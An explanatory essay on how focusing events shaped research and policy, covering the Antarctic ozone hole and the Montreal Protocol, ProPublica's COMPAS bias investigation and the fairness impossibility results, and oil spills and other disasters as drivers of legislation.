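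Farman and colleagues concluded that the usual forecasts could not be trusted for the whole planet, since they came from simple models of a single latitude, 30° north, and people accepted them by default as global estimates. They also concluded that the cause of the ozone loss was probably chemical, because winds in the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed while CFCs had been building up. They suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic air unusually sensitive to chlorine. They were right about the cold and the chlorine, but Solomon notes that the reactions they proposed were wrong.

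Specialists had expected the first losses to appear about 40 kilometres up, with total ozone falling by only about 1% a decade. The Halley data showed a far faster loss, in one season over Antarctica. The finding supported Molina and Rowland's general concern about CFCs, but it also showed that the models were wrong about how quickly and where ozone would be lost.

The team hesitated before publishing, because the values were lower than anyone had thought possible. ICI, a British maker of CFCs that had obtained the paper in advance, also called Farman. By his account in *Joseph Farman 1930 2013* (2013), the company told him he must not publish because "it is not science", and he answered that the paper proved nothing but that he would publish it anyway.

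### Why NASA did not report the loss first

NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978. According to a well-known story, it missed the hole because its computers automatically threw away the low readings as errors, and its scientists found them only when they went back to their data after the British paper. Benedick told the Senate much the same thing in 2005.

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), written by two NASA scientists who worked on the data, and *What did NASA know?* (Schmidt, 2017) describe what actually happened. The software estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's readings with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units (DU). It flagged values far outside that range because it could not process them reliably. According to Schmidt, the cut-off was 180 DU. Data processing ran months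 behind, so the team did not work through the October 1983 readings until mid-1984. Once they did, they noticed the large number of flagged values within hours.

The NASA team then checked whether its ageing satellite was in error. The only up-to-date Antarctic measurements available to them came from the South Pole station, which reported a normal value of about 300 DU. Those readings were wrong because the operator had read the wrong channels on the instrument, but the station did not retract them until 1986. The Halley data would have settled the matter, but the British had not sent them to the international archive. In October 1984, new South Pole measurements agreed with the satellite. That December, the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings for a conference in Prague the following August, and the British paper appeared in between.

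The two groups had nearly made contact in October 1983, when Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values. Someone there forwarded the letter to a colleague, but there is no sign that it reached the ozone team in Maryland, which had not yet processed the relevant data anyway. In 1984 a Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, also presented low readings from Syowa station at a conference, but hardly anyone paid attention.

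Farman's account was less favorable to NASA. In an oral history interview that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, he said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data without anyone noticing, and that NASA learned of the problem only around January 1985. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but they had submitted their summary by December 1984, which is hard to reconcile with the legend.

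### From a graph to a hole

The British paper doesn't use the word "hole." *Ozone hole 25 years* (2010) credits the term to Rowland, who came up with it later in 1985. Scientists were slow to accept it, and when NASA's team wanted to use it in their 1986 paper, the journal's referees objected.

The public saw the satellite map and learned the name "ozone hole" at the same time. NASA's team first showed the map in Prague in August 1985 and again at a meeting in Salzburg later that month. It showed that the loss covered a continent, which no single station could establish. Rowland borrowed the image and gave it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November. Newspapers and magazines around the world then ran similar images.

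The hole fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event only in part. Its discovery was sudden, and the hole showed that greater harm was possible. But the ozone loss had been growing for years, which makes it an indicator, and specialists could read about it six months before the public saw it. The hole also hurt nobody directly, since almost no one lives in Antarctica.

### The search for a cause

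When the *New York Times* published its article, scientists still had three plausible explanations for the ozone loss. Chlorine from CFCs might be destroying the ozone, air containing little ozone might be rising from below and displacing the ozone-rich air, or the sun's activity cycle might be responsible. Farman thought his team had largely ruled out rising air because they had found no shift in winds or temperatures, but colleagues kept telling him that air movements explained everything.

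Measurements inside the hole could settle the question, because only the first explanation required large amounts of reactive chlorine there. In 1986 Solomon and other scientists went to McMurdo, the American station in Antarctica, where they found two telltale chlorine compounds at roughly 100 times their abundance elsewhere. In 1987 researchers flew instruments south from Chile into the hole. Along the way, levels of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, rose sharply, and ozone fell in the same places.

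Solomon and her colleagues had meanwhile worked out that the models, which included only reactions between gases, lacked the reactions that occur on cloud particles. When the stratosphere cools below about −78°C in the polar winter, thin clouds form, and reactions on their particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into reactive ones. When sunlight returns in spring, that chlorine starts to destroy ozone. This explained why the loss was so severe over Antarctica and why it came in September and October.

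The effect on research was large. Physical chemists began studying reactions on cloud particles, modellers moved from two dimensions to three, and expeditions went to the Arctic to look for similar losses. Solomon, whose own career was affected, writes that the Halley paper "abruptly transformed" the careers of hundreds of scientists, but she gives no counts of papers or grants to compare with the field's earlier growth. Still, the link between the discovery and the research is unusually easy to trace, because scientists would not have flown research aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole without knowing it existed.

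Prior research made that response possible. The chlorine theory was eleven years old, the satellite was already in orbit, and a large international group had just finished its assessment. The hole gave these researchers an urgent problem that they could not solve with their models. Benedick recalls that in 1985 the British government stopped funding the Antarctic work that had revealed the loss, for what he believes were political reasons. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association paid for it instead. Its members opposed controls on CFCs but wanted to know whether controls were coming.

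### Whether the hole produced the Montreal Protocol

The timing is the best argument that the discovery of the ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol. In March 1985 governments would agree only to do more research, and in September 1987 they agreed to control CFCs. The discovery was the most obvious event in between. UKRI, the British research funding body, states that the Halley work "led directly" to the protocol. Shanklin's explanation is more specific. He says that scientists could show politicians a picture, and that the link between ultraviolet light and cancer turned an obscure bit of chemistry into a public health issue. The introduction to an oral history of another American negotiator, published by ADST, also says that the hole spurred countries to agree.

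Benedick, who helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, gives a different account. He told the Senate that "the arguments for controlling CFCs rested on unproven scientific theories". Negotiators relied on computer models that predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions. The hole was alarming, but most scientists considered it an anomaly because it did not match the models and might have had natural causes. He describes the protocol as "not a response to harmful developments or events, but rather preventive action".

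The American delegation had a tactical reason for leaving the hole out of its argument. If it had based its case on the hole and the cause had turned out to be the weather, opponents could have dismissed the whole theory. Benedick says he insisted that his team never exaggerate the science because he feared the other side would use it against them.

A chief negotiator has reason to favour this version, since a treaty based on foresight reflects better on the people who negotiated it. Delegates and ministers can also be influenced by things they do not cite in meetings, such as newspaper coverage. Yet Solomon, who otherwise gives the Halley paper enormous credit, agrees with him on this point. She describes policymakers' first response to the paper as "cool" and thinks they did not want to upset the delicate diplomacy begun in Vienna until the science was clear. Bhartia and McPeters say the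 hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing.

Historians such as Edward Parson give more weight to scientific assessments, diplomacy and industry's interests than to the hole in explaining the treaty. The assessments gave governments with very different positions a common body of evidence. In September 1986, three months before formal negotiations opened, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 American producers and users, announced that it would accept international controls. Falkner (2005) describes how leading producers, including DuPont and ICI, first opposed a binding agreement, later supported one, and then competed to sell substitutes. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives had been making political action easier long before the treaty was signed.

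A purely commercial explanation also has weaknesses. In *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, Grundmann (1998) finds the two conventional explanations, one firm's pursuit of profits and the consensus of an expert community, too simple for the evidence. European producers had much the same technology as American ones, yet they resisted controls for longer. Benedick's team once found an official European Community instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC maker. Moving the Europeans took bargaining, and the American position nearly collapsed in 1987, when Reagan administration officials suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Ridicule from Congress, scientists and the press helped defeat them, and Reagan personally confirmed the policy of strong controls.

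The hole could have had an indirect effect through either industry or the public. The Alliance changed its position ten months after the *New York Times* printed the satellite image, and the public that laughed at the sunglasses had probably seen such images too. Benedick attributes the industry's shift to a growing scientific consensus, but nobody can say how much of that consensus came from models and how much from the Antarctic measurements.

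UKRI quotes a 2015 Deloitte estimate that the protocol would have come five to ten years later if Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin had not found the hole when they did. That is hard to believe, because NASA's team was due to present the same phenomenon in Prague three months after the British paper appeared, and Schmidt expects that the negotiations would have gone much the same way. Such a delay would be more plausible if nobody had noticed the hole for years. Even then, the estimate depends on the hole having mattered to the first treaty, which is disputed.

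Governments would most likely have signed some agreement around 1987 even without the discovery of the ozone hole, because talks were under way, the largest producing country wanted controls, and its industry had stopped resisting. The discovery may well have made the agreement stronger or easier for governments to win support for at home, but the available accounts don't establish how much.

### From a partial cut to a phase-out

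The evidence for the hole's influence is much stronger for the period after the protocol was signed in 1987. The protocol covered only eight chemicals and required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. About two weeks after the signing, scientists announced preliminary results from the aircraft flights, which showed high chlorine levels and the worst Antarctic ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international review, the Ozone Trends Panel, concluded that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the loss. It also found that ozone had declined by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.

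These results undermined the treaty's targets, which were based on models that had predicted neither the hole nor the extent of the northern losses. The models were therefore probably underestimating future damage. New studies also suggested that the Antarctic loss would be permanent if atmospheric chlorine stayed at its level of the time, about three parts per billion. For the hole to close, chlorine had to fall to about two parts per billion, its level in the early 1970s, but the treaty would only slow its accumulation.

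DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs altogether. IISD's history links the decision to the scientific assessment, and the timing supports that. The hole influenced DuPont mainly through the research it had prompted, and it was not the only reason for the decision. The panel had also found ozone losses above the countries where most of DuPont's customers lived, and every producer already knew from the protocol that the market would shrink. A company that expected to sell substitutes had less to lose from a full phase-out than it would have had in 1974.

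The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989. In London in 1990, its members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to control more chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. Solomon credits the Halley paper with the fast ratification and the stricter amendments. Bhartia and McPeters doubt that the paper influenced the signing, but say there is "no doubt" that it helped the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out. Countries also had financial and trade incentives to join. Richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply, and members restricted trade in products containing CFCs. Frank Biermann, a scholar of environmental governance, says in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* that it is still unclear whether the fund or the trade restrictions did more to bring countries in.

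The treaty's design also helped governments tighten the limits quickly. The negotiators had required regular scientific reviews because they knew how uncertain their models were. When the evidence from Antarctica arrived, governments could revise the limits without negotiating a new treaty.

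## How a news investigation gave researchers a problem and a dataset: COMPAS, 2016

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. On 23 May 2016 the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica reported that one of these scores, COMPAS, made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) called the software "biased against blacks". By the end of the year four groups of researchers had written papers relevant to the dispute, and ProPublica's data later became a standard dataset for testing whether an algorithm is fair.

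As with the ozone hole, the news was a measurement of something that had been happening for years. Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica got its data, had been scoring nearly everyone it arrested since 2008. The article meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, although the US attorney general had publicly raised the same concern two years earlier.

### Fairness research before the story

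Computer scientists were publishing on discrimination by algorithms well before 2016. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) traces the popularity of the field's older datasets to papers from 2008 and 2009. One of these, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census survey and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Another, German Credit, describes people who borrowed from a German bank in the 1970s.

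The field got its own meeting on 12 December 2014, when Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at a large machine-learning conference in Montreal. In their announcement, they described growing anxiety about machine learning in hiring, healthcare, education and policing. They also cited a White House review from earlier that year, which warned that big data could do harm beyond the loss of privacy. One participant, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had left a job in industry in 2011 to study these questions. She recalled in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that hardly anyone had seemed interested at the time.

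Criminologists had been studying risk scores for far longer but had rarely tested them for racial bias. Sarah Desmarais, who reviewed 19 American instruments in 2013, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of US studies on the question. Two studies had compared COMPAS's accuracy across races. One, published in 2009 by the score's creator and two colleagues, found it 67% accurate for Black men and 69% accurate for white men. The other, by Florida State University researchers in 2010, found "equivalent" accuracy across races in Broward County. Neither study checked whether the score wrongly rated one group as dangerous more often than the other.

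In 2014 Attorney General Eric Holder warned that risk scores might be adding to racial disparities and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so ProPublica studied them instead.

### What ProPublica measured

The company Northpointe sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The scores are based on 137 questions that defendants answer themselves or officials answer from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take drugs, but none is about race. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe kept the formula secret, so the reporters tested COMPAS's predictions instead.

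The reporters used public-records requests to get the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They then matched names and dates of birth to court records and checked who faced charges for a new crime within two years, the same period that Northpointe used. The main analysis covered about 7,200 people and counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

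Of the defendants with medium or high scores, 61% were arrested again. Predictions of violent crime were much less accurate, and only 20% of the people predicted to commit a violent crime did so.

ProPublica's central result was that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of the white ones. That is roughly 800 of 1,800 Black defendants and 350 of 1,500 white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated 47.7% of the white defendants and 28.0% of the Black defendants as low risk.

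When the reporters used a statistical model to adjust for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This figure is less reliable than the raw error rates because it depends on scores changing linearly with age, which they apparently do not.

The article opened by comparing Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, with Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white. Borden and a friend had briefly taken a child's bicycle and a scooter, and COMPAS rated her high risk. Prater had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery, but COMPAS rated him low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for another theft. The comparison made a statistical complaint easy to understand, though two cases are weak evidence about thousands of scores.

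### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that a given score meant the same risk for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own data roughly supported this. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers with no stake in COMPAS, defended it in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They compared the rates of new arrests at each level of risk. Among low-risk defendants, 29% of white people and 35% of Black people were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. If anything, the same rating slightly understated the chance of a new arrest for Black defendants.

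Flores and his co-authors also objected that ProPublica had tested the score on people awaiting trial, whereas Northpointe had developed it for people on probation or parole. They added that the reporters had ignored the standards psychologists use to test for bias and had merged medium scores with high ones. The merging matters less than it seems, since Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a large gap in error rates remained when only the highest scores counted as a prediction of reoffending.

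The two sides were using different rows of the same table.

| In ProPublica's data | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

### Why both sides could be right

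MIT Technology Review's *Inspecting Algorithms for Bias* (2017) quotes Krishna Gummadi, a computer scientist who studies fairness, who thought both sides were right. ProPublica had counted how many of the people who were not arrested again had received a higher-risk rating, while Northpointe had counted how many of the people with that rating were arrested again.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed how the two calculations are connected. Her equation uses four quantities, each of which applies to one group of defendants:

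- p is the base rate, the share of the group who are arrested again.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who are arrested again.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people arrested again whom the score had rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not arrested again whom the score had rated higher risk.

In a group of N people, pN are arrested again. The score correctly flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of false flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who are not arrested again gives the false positive rate:

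FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people are arrested again and the score flags 325 of them. Because only 60% of flags are correct, it must also flag about 217 of the 500 people who are not arrested again, for a false positive rate of 43%. In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The score flags 260 of the 400 people who are arrested again and about 173 of the other 600, for a false positive rate of 29%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who is not arrested again is much more likely to be flagged in the first group.

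Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29% while keeping PPV at 0.6 would mean missing 57% of the people in that group who are arrested again, compared with 35% in the other group. As long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, groups with equal PPVs can't have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

The equation made some gap unavoidable, but its size depended on the score and on where people drew the line between low and higher risk. The actual gap, 45% to 23%, was wider than in the example, mainly because COMPAS also missed far fewer of the Black defendants who were arrested again.

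Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that give a probability instead of a simple rating. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that in each group about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of a new arrest are arrested again. The other two are that the average score is the same in both groups among people who are arrested again, and also among people who are not. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those two cases is approximately true.

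None of this settles which kind of fairness should come first. Chouldechova showed why the choice matters with a hypothetical rule under which everyone rated high-risk gets a longer sentence. The average extra punishment for non-reoffenders in one group, compared with those in the other, is the added time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the rating added 12 months, ProPublica's figures would imply that Black defendants who would not be arrested again would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not be. Real judges do not follow a rule this simple, but the calculation shows how a score that means the same thing for everyone can still do more harm to one group.

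### A dispute that researchers could download

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, first hoped to repair COMPAS. "We thought, can we fix it?" he says in ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*. He and his colleagues downloaded the data, realised that no repair could satisfy both sides, and set out to prove it. They posted their paper in September 2016, four months after ProPublica's investigation.

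Others followed within weeks. Chouldechova posted her paper in October, and a group of Stanford researchers explained the conflict in the Washington Post that month (2016). Hardt, who had helped start the FAT/ML workshop, published a paper with Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposing a definition of fairness based on equal error rates. Most of these people already had the necessary mathematical skills, and some were already working on fairness, but the article gave them a shared case.

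ProPublica had put its data online, so anyone could test a new method on data about real defendants without spending months on records requests. Even Flores and his co-authors, who thought the analysis was wrong, thanked the reporters for releasing the data. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe also gave researchers an example with which to introduce their papers. Kleinberg's team used it as the first of three motivating examples, ahead of online advertising and medical tests.

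The impossibility results raised further questions, such as which condition to relax and how much accuracy would be lost by doing so. Chouldechova began work on one of these almost immediately, changing how the COMPAS scores were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. She told ProPublica that the share of correct predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants.

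The COMPAS dispute suited academics better than the Morris worm did because it was unresolved and precise, and studying it took few resources. The worm did far more immediate damage, but it mostly created engineering work.

### How much of the field's growth came from COMPAS

Fabris and his co-authors looked at 558 papers on fairness from seven major conferences and a set of related workshops between 2014 and June 2021. Of these, 81 papers, or about 15%, used the COMPAS data. The Adult dataset appeared in 118 and German Credit in 35.

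The article's effect is hard to estimate from these totals. Many of the 81 papers tested general methods and could have used Adult instead, so attributing them all to the story would overstate its effect. But the total also leaves out papers inspired by the dispute that contain no experiments on the data. Fabris and colleagues do not break the figures down by year, so the figures cannot show whether the field grew faster after May 2016 than before.

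The field's main conference, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now known as FAccT), first met in 2018, less than two years after the story. The timing makes it look like a response to the story, but the workshop it succeeded began in 2014 and might well have become a conference anyway.

The first conference's proceedings, published by PMLR, also covered much more than the COMPAS dispute. They included work on gender stereotypes in Bollywood films and the automatic analysis of social media posts, as well as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's well-known study of how accurately commercial software classified faces. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports that the conference had published 224 papers and extended abstracts by 2021.

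There is much better evidence that ProPublica's article redirected research on fairness in algorithms than that it caused the field to grow. Kleinberg has described the steps from the story to his theorem, and the 81 papers show how widely researchers used the dataset. ProPublica did not create the field, which would very probably have grown anyway as machine learning spread into hiring, lending and policing. Without the article, somebody would probably still have proved a similar theorem eventually, since the algebra is short, but prediction of new arrests might not have become the field's standard example.

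### An error in the data and a narrow benchmark

Researchers used the dataset for three years before anyone described a basic mistake in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that it included people whom Broward County had scored after 1 April 2014. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so they covered less than two years for each of these people. The reporters had correctly removed those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had been rearrested.

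The extra cases raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. They didn't affect ProPublica's main finding, because a false positive rate depends only on people who are not arrested again, and all 998 had been. The false negative rates hardly changed either. But the correction made COMPAS look less accurate. Among defendants it had rated higher risk, the share arrested again fell from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. Northpointe and Flores's team had both reanalysed the data without spotting the error.

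Other problems are harder to correct. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and criminal justice specialists, point out in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that the data record arrests, not crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. An algorithm could predict arrests with equal error rates across racial groups and still be unfair to people who had behaved in the same way.

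The files also don't show which defendants were released before trial and which stayed in jail, where they had less opportunity to be arrested again. Researchers clean the data in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. Bao and her co-authors advise against using COMPAS as a general test of new methods.

Researchers have kept using COMPAS out of habit. Once a dataset is well known, they need to run their method on it to show that it improves on earlier ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms from Bao's team and acknowledges that COMPAS has no reliable ground truth, but still reports results on it so that readers can compare them with those of the method the paper builds on.

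The more serious complaint is that easily available data encouraged narrow work. Bao and colleagues argue that computer scientists who treated COMPAS as a technical exercise ignored decades of research on how courts use risk scores. Laufer's team, which included Kleinberg, found that papers at FAccT concentrated heavily on machine learning and numerical definitions of fairness, at the expense of policy and governance.

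COMPAS can't be the only reason for this. It most likely strengthened an existing preference, since researchers trained in machine learning would probably have favoured numerical problems anyway. The Adult dataset also suits the same kind of exercise, and the field had plenty of alternatives. Fabris and his co-authors documented 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared in only one paper.

### What changed in the courts

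Courts changed much less than research did. Broward County had adopted COMPAS to relieve its crowded jails without building another, and it paid only about $22,000 a year for it. When the article came out, a county official promised to study the findings closely. Late in 2016, officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores in response to the investigation or the papers that followed.

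Defendants in Wisconsin were challenging COMPAS before the story ran. One was Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. In 2013 a judge saw Zilly's scores, rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in prison. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months after the creator of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing.

Another defendant, Eric Loomis, took his case to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which heard arguments the month before ProPublica published. In July 2016 the court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, though it required written warnings about the score's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case the following year, which left the ruling in place. In January 2017 the Wisconsin State Public Defender (2017) repeated the headline of ProPublica's follow-up and told readers that the new research could support a challenge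 based on racial bias.

As late as 2021, Bao and her co-authors described risk scores as in use across the country for decisions on bail, sentencing, probation and parole. Laufer and colleagues surveyed members of the FAccT community and found that they generally thought the field had had less practical impact than expected, although only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied.

One reason is that researchers had not agreed on a remedy for courts, and in Kingdon's theory a remedy has to be ready when attention arrives. A county could make the error rates more equal, but a given score would then mean different things for different groups. It could drop the scores, but judges would then decide unaided, and their decisions may be more biased. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues also applies to people's risk estimates. A county had to choose an approach, while academics could publish papers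 about the disagreement without resolving it.

Judges also make the final decision in most places, and many ignore the scores. John Hurley, who handled most of Broward County's pretrial release hearings, told ProPublica in 2016 that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Some studies suggest that judges depart from the recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Bao and her co-authors found little conclusive evidence on whether risk scores reduce or increase racial disparities in the long run.

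## Why some striking events change little

The Morris worm, the ozone hole and the COMPAS investigation are a biased sample. People still tell these stories because computer security, ozone protection and algorithmic fairness all became respectable concerns. Even if nine out of ten striking events changed nothing, these three cases would look the same, because hardly anyone writes retrospectives about the other nine.

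Accounts of environmental law often reason from successes in the same way. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in *Natural Resources and Environment*, describes a pattern of crises prompting Congress to legislate. Its examples are the toxic waste at Love Canal, the Bhopal chemical disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, each of which led to a law. But working back from laws to disasters can't show how many disasters led to no law. Birkland admits that research on focusing events has a similar problem, since scholars tend to pick policy areas prone to disaster and so may be choosing cases partly by their outcome.

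### Disasters in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered countries whether or not reform had followed their disasters. Under a UN plan adopted in 2005, governments graded their own progress on 22 disaster-prevention activities from 1 to 5. The team calculated how much each country's average grade changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared this change with the number and severity of natural disasters the country had suffered in the first period, relative to its own long-term average.

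Countries that had unusually bad years for disasters did not improve more than others, although they should have if disasters drive reform. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Japan reported no change after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, while Chile, which had also suffered unusually costly disasters, reported the second-largest improvement of all.

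Self-awarded grades are a crude measure, and averages over several years could hide a quick response to one dramatic event. The result shows that disasters do not usually lead to reform, though it doesn't rule out that some do.

One possible reason is that disasters use up the resources needed for reform. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models voters who see a disaster, overestimate the chance of another and want more done about climate change. Meanwhile, the government has lost economic output and must rebuild, which leaves less money, staff time and political attention for new policy. If the second effect is larger, concern rises but the government produces less policy.

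Galanis and his co-authors illustrate this with the winter of 1990, when eight major storms struck Western Europe in quick succession. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more disasters than usual that year. Over the next decade these four passed fewer laws to limit climate change than twelve other Western European countries did, although concern about global warming tended to rise most where the storms did the most economic damage. The researchers rightly call this an illustration rather than a test, because sixteen countries is a small sample, none of them had such laws before 1990, and a simple count gives a minor law the same weight as a major one.

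### Why the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to a law

The *Exxon Valdez* spill is the standard example of a disaster that changed policy. The tanker lost almost 11 million gallons of oil in Alaskan waters on 24 March 1989, and the spill led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) writes that public outrage at the highly visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock.

Congress did not pass a comprehensive oil spill liability bill despite several large spills in the 1970s. The *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Nantucket in December 1976 and leaked 8.5 million gallons. The *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million gallons off France in 1978, and a Mexican well, Ixtoc I, released at least 125 million starting in 1979. Congress passed only a narrower law on offshore drilling, in 1978. The bill's sponsor, Jones (1989), recalled in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* that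 his committee had approved a version in every Congress since 1975 and that the full House had passed a version in five of those Congresses. The main obstacle was disagreement over whether federal law should override the states' own liability laws and clean-up funds.

An event can even take attention away from a related problem. In 1980 Love Canal drew Congress's attention to hazardous waste, and supporters of the oil bill attached it to the hazardous-waste bill. Negotiators dropped the oil provisions at the last stage. The new law became known as "Superfund", a nickname first used for the oil bill.

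Lawmakers had an unusually complete remedy ready before the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989. NOAA's *30 Years Ago* records that Jones introduced the latest bill on 16 March, eight days before the spill. Congress had approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel in 1986 to finance the compensation fund, and the tax needed only a further law to take effect. The spill's setting also set it apart from earlier ones. Birkland argues that television pictures of oiled animals in a supposedly untouched wilderness made it far more shocking than a spill in an industrial port would have been. Afterwards, oil company representatives testified to Congress less often, and when they did, they preferred to discuss oil spills in general.

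Even so, the law took about seventeen months. Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, reports that arguments stalled it even though both parties, industry and environmental groups agreed that legislation was necessary. More spills, including three in American waters within two days in June 1989, kept the subject in the news. Both chambers approved the law unanimously in their final votes.

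The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 is a useful comparison with the *Exxon Valdez* spill because it involved the same kind of harm and the same legislature. It released about 168 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, fifteen times as much as the *Exxon Valdez*, but Congress did not respond as it had in 1989, as Isacks points out in *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later*. Members of the presidential commission on the spill gave Congress a D for failing to pass any legislation in response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012). Congress passed the RESTORE Act later that year, but the act only shared penalty money with the Gulf states and did not address drilling safety, according to The Conversation's *BP paid a steep price for the Gulf oil spill*.

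Part of the explanation for the difference may be that the 1990 law already existed, so the gap was smaller and BP faced heavy penalties under it. The executive branch could also act without Congress. The Interior Department set up a new safety bureau, which issued rules on well control in 2016, according to The Conversation's *A decade after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, offshore drilling is still unsafe*. Anyone looking only at Congress would miss these changes, though the Trump administration later relaxed some of the safety reforms. Size clearly doesn't explain the difference, and neither does the lack of a remedy, since the commission had supplied recommendations.

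### When each side already has an explanation

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island melted part of a reactor's fuel, but it did no visible damage and apparently killed nobody. Birkland found that the nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss the accident before Congress than the oil industry was to discuss the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The nuclear industry's representatives presented the accident as a success because the plant's back-up systems had prevented something worse, though opponents of nuclear power could treat the same facts as a narrow escape.

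Both sides had taken positions before the accident, so it gave each of them another argument. One side could present it as evidence that the safety system worked, which is harder to do with a spill that coats sea otters in oil. Stricter regulation had also been under way for about five years, which left Congress less to change.

School shootings are plainly harmful, but people disagree about their causes. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, different people blamed the availability of guns, violent video games, popular music, lax parenting and a shortage of money for prevention programmes. DeLeo and colleagues explain that in such conflicts each group floods the debate with its own account, partly to keep its rivals' proposals off the agenda. Attention to the problem then rises, but opinion does not move towards any one remedy.

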